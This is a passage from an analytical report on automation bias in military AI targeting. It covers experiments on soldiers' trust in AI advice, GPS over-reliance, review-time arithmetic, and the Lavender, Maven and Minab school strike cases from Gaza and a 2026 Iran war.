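| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 civilians | Identify an aircraft, then keep or change the answer after advice | Cadets followed wrong advice less often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approve or reject a strike | More approvals with human intelligence; detail closed the gap |
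| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire while watching a video | No significant effect of AI labels |
| Lushenko | Nearly 100 senior US officers | Rate trust in an imaginary technology | More trust with precision, supervision and legal compliance |

These results can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. The West Point study compared cadets with civilians, the Israeli study compared information from human officers with information from software, and the Australian study compared conditions with and without labels. Cadets could be less biased than civilians and still follow AI too much. Israeli personnel could prefer human officers to software and still be better off with software than with no help at all.

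How much participants could see for themselves probably explains some of the remaining difference. The Australian trainees watched a person on video for up to 20 seconds and gave the labels little weight. The cadets saw a partly hidden aircraft for a few seconds and sometimes deferred to the advice. Participants in Holbrook's drone experiments had only their memory, and most deferred. People seem to rely on advice more when their own evidence is weaker, which is sensible. But no experiment on soldiers has varied only the strength of participants' own evidence, and Holbrook's participants were civilians.

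The type of advice also differed. A gunner shown the label "rifle" must still decide whether the person holding it is a threat, while a cadet in the West Point task who is told that an aircraft is an enemy has the full answer. As in the experiment on pilots and icing, a bare label may be easier to disregard than a full answer. The Israeli personnel also had more reason than the cadets to resist a recommendation, because approving one meant attacking, with harm to bystanders described in advance, whereas a wrong answer in the aircraft task had no consequences.

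Differences in feedback are less likely to explain the disagreement. The cadets and the civilians had practised with feedback on their own performance, but all they knew about the adviser came from a sentence about its testing. The Australian trainees had only a warning. Participants in both studies were therefore reacting to a description of an unfamiliar aid, much as a unit might in its first week with new software.

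Experience and nationality may also matter, but these studies cannot separate their effects from those of other factors. The Israeli personnel serve in a force that has used AI to recommend targets in Gaza, and many may have formed opinions of such systems before the experiment. Lushenko found greater trust among officer cadets than among senior officers, which suggests that rank or age matters within one country. West Point cadets may therefore be poor stand-ins for the officers they will become. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services.

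### From a survey to combat

The West Point and Australian experiments used aids whose advice was wrong about half the time. No armed force would knowingly field such an aid, and a unit is more likely to have one that is right 99% of the time. Only about one participant in ten would see that aid fail in ten rounds, so testing how people respond to rare failures takes hundreds of rounds per person, or weeks of use. In Manzey's and Skitka's laboratories, complacency developed over a series of mostly correct outputs. It has little chance to develop in a survey with a median length of 12 minutes, like the one at West Point.

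Defense One (2026) reported that the West Point researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle make military personnel more likely to trust faulty output. A time limit of a few seconds is a mild form of that pressure, and the study's figures for automation bias come only from the easier rounds. In the survey of 9,000 people, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. This may not be bias, because people have good reason to take advice when a whole identifying feature of an aircraft is hidden.

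Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are studying their judgement, and they have no commander waiting for an answer. Lushenko notes that the norms leaders set can affect whether subordinates adopt AI. An officer may want to appear careful and sceptical in a survey, but quick in a headquarters that counts the targets it processes. The crew of the Gettysburg also had to deal with failing equipment, orders over the radio and one another's mistakes, and none of these experiments tested a crew working together.

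The West Point figures also leave out errors of omission, in which people overlook something because an aid is silent. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so Kahn and colleagues could not test for these errors. The Israeli task could not test for them either, because it started with a proposed strike. An air-defence operator or an analyst watching a drone feed spends most of a shift with no alert on the screen, and the studies give no estimate of how often they would miss a threat that the software had also missed.

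## What reliance on GPS navigation shows, and where the comparison fails

The experiments on soldiers lasted minutes, which is too short for habits of reliance to form, whereas people have followed satellite navigation daily for years. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a network of satellites whose signals let a receiver calculate its position. A navigation app adds a map and recommends a route, so it is a decision aid, and probably the one most soldiers have used longest. Its history is good evidence of how people stop checking an aid, but a poor guide to how far they should rely on software that proposes targets.

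### How drivers stop checking

A driver who has just installed a navigation app may check its directions against the road signs. The two usually agree, and she finds out whether the route worked as soon as the trip ends. After a few hundred trips, she follows the directions without thinking about them. *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?* attributes the popularity of these apps mainly to the mental effort they save and the mistakes they prevent.

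This is often reasonable because the errors do little harm. If one route in 200 is wrong and delays her by 20 minutes, spending two minutes checking every route would take 400 minutes for each 20-minute delay avoided. Her experience is also good evidence about the roads she normally uses. After 500 trips without a serious error, she can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors on similar trips is below about 0.6%.

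The habit becomes dangerous where errors are more common or more harmful. In Herisau, Switzerland, cars and delivery lorries looking for a residential street keep getting stuck on a steep gravel hiking trail that is closed to vehicles, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's article *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*. In Rio de Janeiro, the mistake can be fatal. The OECD's *Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas* (2025) collects news reports of apps sending drivers into gang-controlled areas, where gunmen shot them. These drivers could not have learned about that risk from hundreds of uneventful trips elsewhere.

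### Serious accidents

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) published the first systematic study of serious accidents involving navigation devices, *Understanding "Death by GPS"*. No official database existed, so they searched English-language news reports from 2010 onwards and found 158 incidents, in which 52 people died. Ninety of the incidents were crashes, and in another 31 the vehicle got stuck or stranded. Another 25 were detours, including one by skiers who set out for La Plagne in the Alps and arrived in Plagne, 715 kilometres away.

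The researchers identified a technological cause in about 120 incidents. In 64 of these, the map had missing or incorrect information about the road, most often its width, surface or clearance under a bridge. None of the incidents resulted from an inaccurate position fix, although software that moves the displayed position to the nearest road probably contributed to three cases of people driving along railway tracks. Drivers therefore had good reason to trust the receiver's position but much less reason to trust the recommended route. This difference supports the need for what Lee and See call functional specificity.

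Of the drivers whose home area the researchers could establish, 78% were outside it. One who drove into a swamp said she did not know the area and had assumed the road was fine. People probably use navigation more when they are away from home, so the figure does not prove that each trip away from home is riskier. But drivers in an unfamiliar area have less local knowledge to help them catch a mistake.

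The death toll overstates the harm from following bad directions. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, almost half. In one, a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. That driver was distracted by the device but did not necessarily trust it too much.

News reports are also an uneven sample. Journalists favour fatal and unusual accidents, and investigators may never discover that a device played a part in a crash with no witnesses. About 97% of the reports came from five English-speaking countries. The study's greatest limitation is that it counts accidents but not trips, so it cannot show how risky navigation devices are or whether paper maps are safer. Lin and colleagues think the devices have probably saved many lives. *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, by Johnson, Shea and Holloway, suggests that choosing not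 to use navigation systems may have caused more accidents than using them.

### Does GPS weaken unaided navigation?

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) studied 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They used detailed questions to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested the participants in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. Participants could learn where objects were by relating them to the landmarks or by memorising turns, which is closer to following GPS directions.

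People who had used GPS for more hours noticed fewer landmarks (a correlation of −0.26) and drew poorer maps of the maze (−0.22). These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS use accounts for about 5% of the variation in map scores.

Thirteen of the 50 participants returned about three years later. The researchers had not planned the follow-up, and many of the others had moved away or were unreachable. Among the 13, those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in map drawing (−0.52) and in one of the maze tests (−0.68). With so few people, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10. Across both stages, the researchers reported 55 correlations between GPS habits and maze performance. Sixteen were statistically significant, and all 16 linked heavier GPS use to worse performance. Chance alone would probably not produce so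 many, but several of the measures overlap, so the 16 results are not independent.

Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS use probably caused the decline. They reason that if poor navigators had turned to GPS to compensate, heavy users should have rated their own sense of direction as worse, and they did not. However, these self-ratings were a poor measure of ability. They had no significant relationship with performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse in a later test. The ratings therefore cannot rule out that weak navigators use GPS more. The researchers also warn against strong conclusions.

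*How is GPS used?* cites several other studies that link dependence on GPS to weaker spatial abilities. One proposed explanation it gives is that heavy users do not practice their own navigation skills. These links have the same weakness, because people who navigate badly have more reason to depend on GPS.

There is better evidence that people learn less about a route when they follow GPS along it. Dahmani and Bohbot describe a 2008 experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues in which people walked six routes with GPS, with a paper map, or unaided after a guide had shown them the way once. At the end of each route, the GPS users were worse than those a guide had shown the way at pointing back to the start and sketching the path they had taken. This immediate effect may matter more to a patrol than any slow loss of ability, since soldiers need to know where they are when the receiver fails.

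### Soldiers without GPS

Walters (2023), in *Getting to the Objective*, applies research of this kind to land navigation by US soldiers. A soldier who lets a GPS receiver keep track of her position stops keeping track of it herself. If the receiver fails, she needs time and mental effort to find her place on the map again, and she remembers little of the ground she has crossed. Walters argues that soldiers over-trust automated navigation despite this risk. His paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment, so it explains how soldiers might lose track of their position but does not measure how often they do.

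Armies have to expect GPS receivers to fail. GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out with radio noise. Johnson and colleagues cite a Johns Hopkins University study that found a $300 jammer could cause a sudden loss of signal. Russia and Ukraine have both jammed satellite navigation extensively during their war. Faults can also arise without jamming. CBS News reported that the US Air Force was lengthening its tests of military receivers after a software upgrade caused a problem.

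Armed forces have bought GPS receivers that resist jamming and still teach soldiers to use a map and compass. The US Army, for example, makes candidates for its Ranger School and its Expert Infantryman Badge find points on the ground without GPS. A soldier who passes such a test may still lose the skill if her unit uses GPS on every exercise afterwards.

A jammed receiver usually stops giving a position, so the soldier knows she needs another way to navigate. Spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false satellite signals, is more dangerous for someone who has stopped checking, because the receiver still shows a position that looks normal.

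A similar hidden failure, though with no enemy involved, caused the 1995 grounding of the Royal Majesty, the cruise ship in Lee and See's example. Johnson and colleagues recount that a fault in the antenna assembly cut off the ship's satellite signal about half an hour after it left port. The navigation system switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, and stopped correcting for wind and current. It sounded a warning for about a second and displayed the letters "DR", which the officers later said they had not seen. The master had told his officers to check the ship's position by plotting it by hand, but they took the positions they plotted from the GPS unit, so the chart matched the display while the ship drifted 17 miles off course.

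The officers' manual plots only repeated the GPS receiver's positions, so they could not provide an independent check on it. Map-and-compass skill is more useful because a soldier who can match the hills around her to the contours on a map can check her position independently, even before anyone knows that the receiver has failed.

### The strike of 5 December 2001

On 5 December 2001, a US Air Force controller accompanying Special Forces north of Kandahar, Afghanistan, was directing air strikes against a Taliban position. In the Washington Post report *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, Loeb (2002) reconstructs what happened from one unnamed senior defence official's account.

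The controller was using a handheld GPS receiver, which soldiers called a "plugger", to calculate the target's coordinates. He first calculated them in degrees, minutes and seconds for a Navy F/A-18. A few minutes later, he calculated them again in decimal degrees for the crew of an approaching B-52 bomber. Then the receiver's battery died. When he replaced it, the receiver showed its own position, as its makers had intended. The controller did not know about this feature and gave the B-52 the receiver's coordinates instead of the target's.

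The 2,000-pound bomb killed three American soldiers and five of their Afghan allies. According to Loeb, it landed on a command post occupied by a group that included Hamid Karzai, soon to become Afghanistan's interim leader. The Pentagon's first account, in *Defense Department Report, December 5*, put the explosion about 100 metres from the troops.

If the official's account is right, this was not automation bias in the usual sense. The receiver correctly showed its own position, but the controller thought it was showing the Taliban's. He needed to know which position the coordinates referred to. Less trust in the accuracy of GPS would not have helped him, because a second reading would have shown the same coordinates.

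He could have checked against the coordinates he had given the F/A-18, but the change of format made them hard to compare. For example, a controller might be at a latitude of 31.755 degrees with a target one kilometre to the north, at 31.764 degrees, or 31 degrees, 45 minutes and 50 seconds. To notice that 31.755 is wrong for the target, he has to convert between the two formats while a bomber waits for his answer.

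The defence official called the error an understandable mistake under stress and blamed poor training. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) put more of the blame on the design, arguing that the software should have checked that the target was a safe distance from the device before transmitting the coordinates. But in the Council's account, unlike Loeb's, the soldier pressed "Fire" after changing the battery. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* also describes the device itself as transmitting the aim point. If the controller passed on the coordinates himself, as Loeb reports, he or the bomber's crew would have had to check the distance.

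A controller's mistake about an American B-1B's targeting capability contributed to another deadly strike in June 2014, when a bomb from the aircraft killed five US soldiers and one Afghan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths*. The investigation found that poor communication and a collective failure to carry out basic procedures also contributed.

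### A route and a target list

| | Navigation app | Targeting decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| **Is there a true answer that the user can see?** | Usually. The car has a definite position, and the driver sees whether she arrives | Sometimes. A clear image may settle a vehicle's type, but whether a person is a lawful target can depend on conduct and role that no image shows |
| **How soon do errors show?** | Usually during the trip | Sometimes after the attack, sometimes never |
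| **Can the user undo them?** | Usually, by turning round | Only before the attack |
| **Does an enemy cause them?** | Rarely in civilian life, but often in war, through jamming and spoofing | Often, through camouflage, decoys and changed tactics |
| **Who bears the cost?** | Mostly the driver, sometimes other road users | Mostly people at or near the target |

These differences limit what an operator can learn from experience. An analyst might review 500 recommendations but find out the truth about only 20 of them. Even if all 20 were right, the error rate could be as high as 14%, by the same calculation that gave an upper limit of 0.6% for the driver. The 20 are also unlikely to be typical. Video of a destroyed building may not reveal who was inside, and a unit may learn nothing more about the people it decided not to attack.

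A targeting aid's record also does not carry over easily from one place to another. A "hostile" label is less likely to be correct where hostile people are rarer, whereas the accuracy of a GPS fix hardly depends on how many enemies are nearby. An enemy who learns what the software looks for can also build decoys that resemble it, whereas nobody deletes a bridge's height from a map to trap a lorry driver.

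Drivers and military analysts differ in whom their mistakes endanger, but the difference is not clear-cut, since 39 of the 90 crashes in Lin and colleagues' collection involved another vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist. Still, a driver usually shares the danger and so has a reason to stop when the road looks wrong. An analyst far from the target has less personal reason to check, and the people harmed by a mistaken strike may have no way to tell her about it. Someone who shares the danger can still miss an error, as the controller did in 2001 when he called the bomb down on his own side.

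Users of military AI probably stop checking it gradually, as drivers do with GPS, and missing feedback could make this worse. A driver can take her passengers' lack of complaint to mean that they have arrived, but an analyst may hear no complaint about a strike either because it was right or because nobody investigated it. If she counts both as successes, her confidence in the software will grow whether or not it is accurate.

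People may also take greater risks when they have a precise aid. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2002 warning from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that some mariners were sailing closer to known hazards because they trusted GPS. A unit with exact target coordinates might likewise accept strikes closer to civilians or its own troops. Exact coordinates make a strike less likely to miss, but they don't help the unit choose the right target.

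Some parts of a targeting system are more like GPS than others. An analyst can easily check a vehicle label against a clear image, but has no similarly easy way to check a list that ranks people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The analyst could reasonably rely on the vehicle labels and still demand separate evidence for every name on the list, even if both appeared on the same screen.

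Soldiers may nevertheless carry their trust in phones over to military equipment. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the spread of consumer GPS encourages an unwarranted belief in the accuracy of navigation systems that lives depend on. They base this on four accidents they picked as illustrations, so it remains a hypothesis. The players who ignored good advice in the Army Research Laboratory's experiment also show that people do not trust all software equally.

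Trust in a phone's map does not justify trust in a target list, whether or not soldiers carry that trust over. The phone's user has seen the map work on past trips, but those trips do not show how often a different program mistakes a civilian for a fighter. For the same reason, a lorry that gets stuck under a low bridge while following GPS directions is not evidence that a targeting system is unreliable.

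## Speed, volume and stress in operations

An analyst's reliance on her software can rise during a busy shift even if her trust in it stays the same, because she has less time to check each recommendation. Suppose she thinks the software is right nine times in ten. If she has 15 minutes for each recommendation, she can look for a second source and decide largely on what she finds. If she has one minute, she has only the software's output and her general opinion of it to go on, so she approves nearly everything.

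Haste can also reduce reliance, as it did for the gunner who had no time to query his identification aid. People under time pressure tend to use whatever is quickest, which in a headquarters is usually the recommendation already on the screen. The effect of haste also depends on the standing rule for unchecked recommendations. A rushed team will rely on the software too much if recommendations go ahead unless somebody objects, but may lose good targets if they wait until somebody confirms them.

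### The arithmetic of review time

The average time available for each recommendation is

minutes per recommendation = (reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing per hour) / recommendations per hour

Suppose four analysts each spend 48 minutes of every hour on reviews, 192 minutes in total. An independent check, such as finding recent imagery that the software has not used, takes 12 minutes, and a glance at the software's own summary takes one minute. The team can fully check 192/12 = 16 recommendations an hour. If R recommendations arrive in an hour and the analysts glance at every one they don't fully check, they can fully check k of them, where 12k + (R − k) = 192, so k = (192 − R)/11.

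| Recommendations per hour | Average minutes for each | Independent checks | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 16 | 100% |
| 60 | 3.2 | 12 | 20% |
| 120 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 5% |
| 192 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Above 16 an hour, some approvals no longer include an independent check. At 192, none do.

Now suppose that 10% of the recommendations are wrong, that a full check catches 90% of those errors, and that a glance catches 20%. At 16 recommendations an hour, about one error gets through every six hours. At 60 an hour, about four get through every hour. Volume has risen less than fourfold, but uncaught errors have risen about 25-fold, even though the software is as accurate as before and the analysts trust it no more than they did.

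A commander could restore full checking at 60 recommendations an hour by assigning 15 analysts or by letting 44 of the recommendations wait. Delay may do little harm when the target is a building, but a missile launcher may fire or drive away. The team could also use its 12 checks on the strikes that would do most harm if they were wrong. But it would have to know which recommendations are risky, and the software's summary may be its only information about that.

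Hourly averages also hide surges. If 16 recommendations arrive within ten minutes and none can wait, the same four analysts have two and a half minutes for each. Adding analysts does not always help. If a check requires a drone to watch a site for 20 minutes, one drone can check only three sites an hour, however many people are watching its video.

A widely repeated figure for the 2026 Iran war, about 86 seconds per targeting decision, conveys the pace of the campaign but not how long anyone spent on a target. War on the Rocks points out that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves that much time for each decision, but this assumes that one person took every decision in turn. Fifty reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war.

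### Stress, fatigue and contrary evidence

The evidence for a recommendation usually appears beside it, while evidence against it may be in another database or a colleague's notes. An operator who cuts her search short is therefore more likely to miss the contrary evidence. For example, if the software displays two supporting sources and the contradiction is in the fourth place she would look, stopping after three leaves her more confident in a wrong recommendation.

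Stress can make people decide too soon even when they have plenty of time. In *Decision making under stress*, Keinan (1987) gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer with no time limit. Students threatened with electric shocks were more likely than the others to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. The students had no automated aid, so the experiment does not measure automation bias. But an operator who behaved the same way would tend to accept the first plausible answer, which is often the aid's.

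In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments, a deadline hurt people's ability to find the right answer more than their willingness to reject a wrong one. An analyst who is stressed and short of time may therefore fail to look for a contradiction, or may find one but have no time to work out what it means.

Fatigue has a less predictable effect. The clinical literature lists the end of a shift among the times when people are least likely to catch an aid's errors. But in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids in states of sleep loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) found that people who had been awake for more than 20 hours were more careful with the aid than they were during the day. The tired participants seemed to compensate by concentrating on possible failures, and they did worse on their secondary task.

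This is a reason to doubt that tired soldiers simply defer to machines, but the experiment covered only one night in a laboratory. A watch officer may have slept badly for weeks, and his secondary tasks may include answering the radio, which he cannot safely neglect. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that organisational pressure, as well as stress and uncertainty, makes decisions less reliable at high tempo. This is plausible, but he analyses the problem without testing it on operators.

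### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

The best-known claim about rushed approvals comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender as software that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and said it had marked as many as 37,000. They said the military had checked a sample and found that about 10% of the marks were wrong. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

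The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is mainly about what Lavender's output meant and what people did before acting on it. Human Rights Watch (2026) has also documented Israel's military use of automated digital tools.

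The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. If that is right, the 20 seconds the officer described may have been the last step in a longer process, and the military would have weakened its independent check just as the volume rose. Neither this report nor the earlier one measured how long approvals took across the force, so the 20-second figure is one officer's account and not an average.

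If the claim is accurate, such a check could catch very few errors. Confirming that a target is a man would not reveal that he is a policeman, or a civilian with the same name as a fighter. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake.

Ten analysts working ten hours a day could have spent 12 minutes on each of 37,000 names and finished in 74 days, so volume alone would not have forced anyone to work so quickly. Commanders may have felt they could not wait, or that a further check was not worth making. An officer who followed a policy of quick approval was not necessarily biased towards the software, since he may have thought the policy reckless and applied it anyway.

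### Maven in the Iran war

In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons, according to senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The Washington Post reported that Maven also issued precise coordinates. Anthropic's language model Claude was used alongside Maven. Sources cited in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) said such tools sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) described a more limited role for Claude, saying it did not create targets directly but helped intelligence officers find points of interest.

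These accounts may differ less than they seem to. A point of interest can become a target when an officer adds it to a list, and a journalist could fairly describe the whole sequence as AI-assisted targeting. Judging an operator's reliance on the AI requires knowing how much checking took place before a point of interest became a target, but none of the accounts gives the time spent on it.

The published accuracy figures for Maven are of little help here. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software may have improved since. The figures also measure how well it recognised objects in images, but the most serious known error of the war seems to have begun in a database.

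### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a missile strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count, and more than 175 according to Iranian officials. Public evidence strongly suggests that the United States was responsible. Just Security cites video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring naval compound that day, and no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible.

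The Pentagon has not published its findings. Associated Press (2026) noted that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released them. KEYT, carrying a CNN report, said that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had received the findings in April from investigators outside the command. By October, officials were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The following account therefore relies largely on leaks.

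The reports agree most closely about outdated intelligence. The school and a Revolutionary Guard base had once shared a compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts that satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. US databases still listed the site as a military facility. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst recorded some of the changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. In The Straits Times' *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion*, Reuters' sources also said that those who prepared the targeting packages appeared to have used outdated intelligence.

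Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, however, told Congress in May that the case was more complex than most because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. Archived copies of the school's website describe it as next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Accounts of the intended target also conflicted. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been an approved target identified as a factory, while another spoke of an arms depot in the same area.

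Whether anyone relied too much on AI is in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. But these accounts do not rule out automation bias, which is itself a human error. The software could have worked as intended while its users skipped a check they should have made.

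Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery among the causes. Focus' *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary of that investigation, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company has since added functions that recheck intelligence.

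If the staff did expect this, and Maven did not perform such a check, the absence of an alert was no evidence that an entry was current. Maven would have raised no alert for a ten-year-old entry either, so the likelihood ratio was one. Treating the absence of an alert as confirmation, and skipping a check for that reason, would be an error of omission of the kind automation bias produces. However, it is unclear from the reports whether the people who approved this target shared the expectation, what they saw on the screen, or whether they had time to look further.

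The public evidence therefore ties the strike to outdated intelligence but does not establish automation bias. Bloomberg's account makes bias a serious possibility, which the unpublished report might confirm. No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. Gupta (2026) notes in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that a former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven had even nominated the school as a target, because the site had probably been on US target lists for years.

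Speed was probably not the main cause either, since the analyst's note had not reached the targeting database in more than six years. But haste seems to have removed a last chance to catch the mistake. CNN's sources said that analysts had been unable to update all the target information before the strikes began. Central Command had also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, which reduces the time for each target as much as a tenfold rise in volume would. Nobody from that team had reviewed the site.

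Armed forces made this kind of mistake before they had such software. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American databases did not show that it had moved.

### Does an approval button prove control?

The Minab strike helped bring the question of human approval before Congress. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a hearing on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses warned on 16 September that an approval button does not prove that a person controls the decision, and said the military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributed to civilian harm.

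The military answers this criticism by saying that people still make the decisions. Cooper has said that AI helps staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while humans keep the final say over what to strike and when. On this view, an officer who no longer spends an hour assembling a file can spend longer thinking about it.

Both sides can be right, depending on what the unit does with the time it saves. Suppose that assembling the file for a target recommendation takes an analyst 60 minutes and an independent check takes 12. A team with 192 analyst-minutes available each hour completes fewer than three recommendations. If software cuts the assembly to two minutes, the team can complete almost 14, about five times as many, and still check each for 12 minutes. If the commander demands 20 times the original number, the team has about 96 seconds to check each one.

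Cooper's argument therefore needs supporting figures, such as how the number of approvals per reviewer changed when Maven arrived. His assurance that humans decide, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has repeated, could be true whether that number rose or fell. The law does not settle the question either. Lyngaas reports that it holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in preparing them.

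War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which the software's sorting determines which options reach the commander. An officer could spend an hour on each proposed target and still not know that the software had ranked a better one too low to display.

### Why casualty figures reveal little about reliance

A high civilian death toll does not by itself show that operators were approving whatever the software proposed, because the toll also depends on the number of strikes, the accuracy of the intelligence, the weapons, and how many bystander deaths the commander was willing to accept. Even a strike on a correctly identified fighter can kill a family. Nor does a low toll show that operators were checking targets carefully, since an unchecked strike on an empty warehouse may kill nobody.

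The number of mistaken strikes is not much better as evidence that a unit relies on its aid without checking. Suppose one unit approves 1,000 recommendations without reading them, from an aid that is right 98% of the time, and hits 20 wrong targets. Another unit checks everything it can, but its intelligence is poor, so 20 of its 200 strikes are mistaken. The totals are equal and the second unit's error rate is five times the first's, but only the first unit relied on its aid without checking.

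Rising volume can also produce more errors even if reliance stays the same. If one entry in 500 on a target list is dangerously out of date and nobody catches these errors, a day with 20 strikes has about a 4% chance of including such an entry. A day with 1,000 strikes would include two on average.

Outsiders often do not know which strikes involved AI. After the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a Central Command official said machine learning had helped to identify them. Airwars calls this the first such public statement by the US military about individual strikes. Iraq said civilian sites were among those hit, but neither statement shows how carefully analysts had checked the software's suggestions. Even members of Congress can lack this information. According to Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*,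 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of the Armed Services Committee said she had "no reason to believe" AI was involved in targeting in Iran but needed to know for certain.

Despite this gap, some writers confidently attribute errors to reliance on automation. Mackiewicz lists the 2021 US drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, as a case in which operators relied on faulty automated cues. Air Force reviewers instead blamed confirmation bias and poor communication among the people involved. They could reach that finding because they reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. To judge reliance on Maven or Lavender in the same way, investigators would need to know what each operator saw and for how long, which other sources they consulted, and which recommendations they rejected.

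## When commanders order the use of a particular tool

Investigators judging an operator's reliance on an aid also need to know what her orders allowed. An analyst who approves a wrong target because she trusted the software makes a different mistake from one who approves it because her commander told her to follow the software. Orders to use a tool vary in how much discretion they leave the operator, and their wording does not always make this clear.

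### Five kinds of use directive

A commander can make a tool available, require people to use it, require them to consult it before a particular decision, require them to follow it unless they override it, or forbid it. The last column of the table gives a fair division of responsibility, which may differ from the legal one.

| Order | What the operator may still decide | Error it makes likelier | Who should answer for the result |
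|---|---|---|---|
| **The tool is available** | Whether to open it, and what to do with its output | Depends on the person: often too little reliance in experts and too much in newcomers | The operator for her decision, the commander for offering a suitable tool |
| **It must be used** | Which tasks to use it for, and how much weight to give it | Using it for tasks it does badly | The operator for her decision, the commander for any pressure to use it where it is unsuitable |
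| **It must be consulted before deciding** | The whole decision, after seeing the advice | Commission errors, when the advice sways her | Mainly the operator, if the commander gave her time to check |
| **It must be followed unless overridden** | Whether to override | Commission errors, and omission errors if silence counts as advice | The commander for errors she had no fair chance to catch, the operator for those she had grounds to stop |
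| **It must no longer be used** | How to do the work without it | Loss of the tool's correct advice | The commander for the loss, the operator for any secret use |

A platoon leader can satisfy an order to use a chatbot by having it correct the spelling in his reports. An order to consult it before choosing a route is more demanding, because it applies every time he chooses one. He can reject the advice, but it may still sway him. Holbrook's participants could ignore the robot, yet they changed their answers more than half the time when it disagreed with them.

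When an operator is ordered to follow a tool unless she overrides it, her freedom depends on how easily she can override it. If she can do so with one click, the order differs little from an order to consult the tool. But if she needs a colonel's permission, which takes two minutes to get, and a missile will arrive in one, she has to follow the tool.

A pilot project for classifying documents may come close to this kind of order. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes a memo of 5 October 2026 from the Deputy Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the Deputy Secretary of Defense). If the pilot meets its goals, a set of AI-aided tools will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original decisions on what to classify. The reference may not be binding, but because it would be the only one, officials would probably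 have to explain why they departed from it.

### When following the aid is the safe career choice

Suppose an aid labels a vehicle hostile, and an operator has orders to follow the aid unless she overrides it. She thinks the label has a 70% chance of being wrong. If a wrong attack and a missed threat would do equal harm, she should override, because overriding would be a mistake only 30% of the time.

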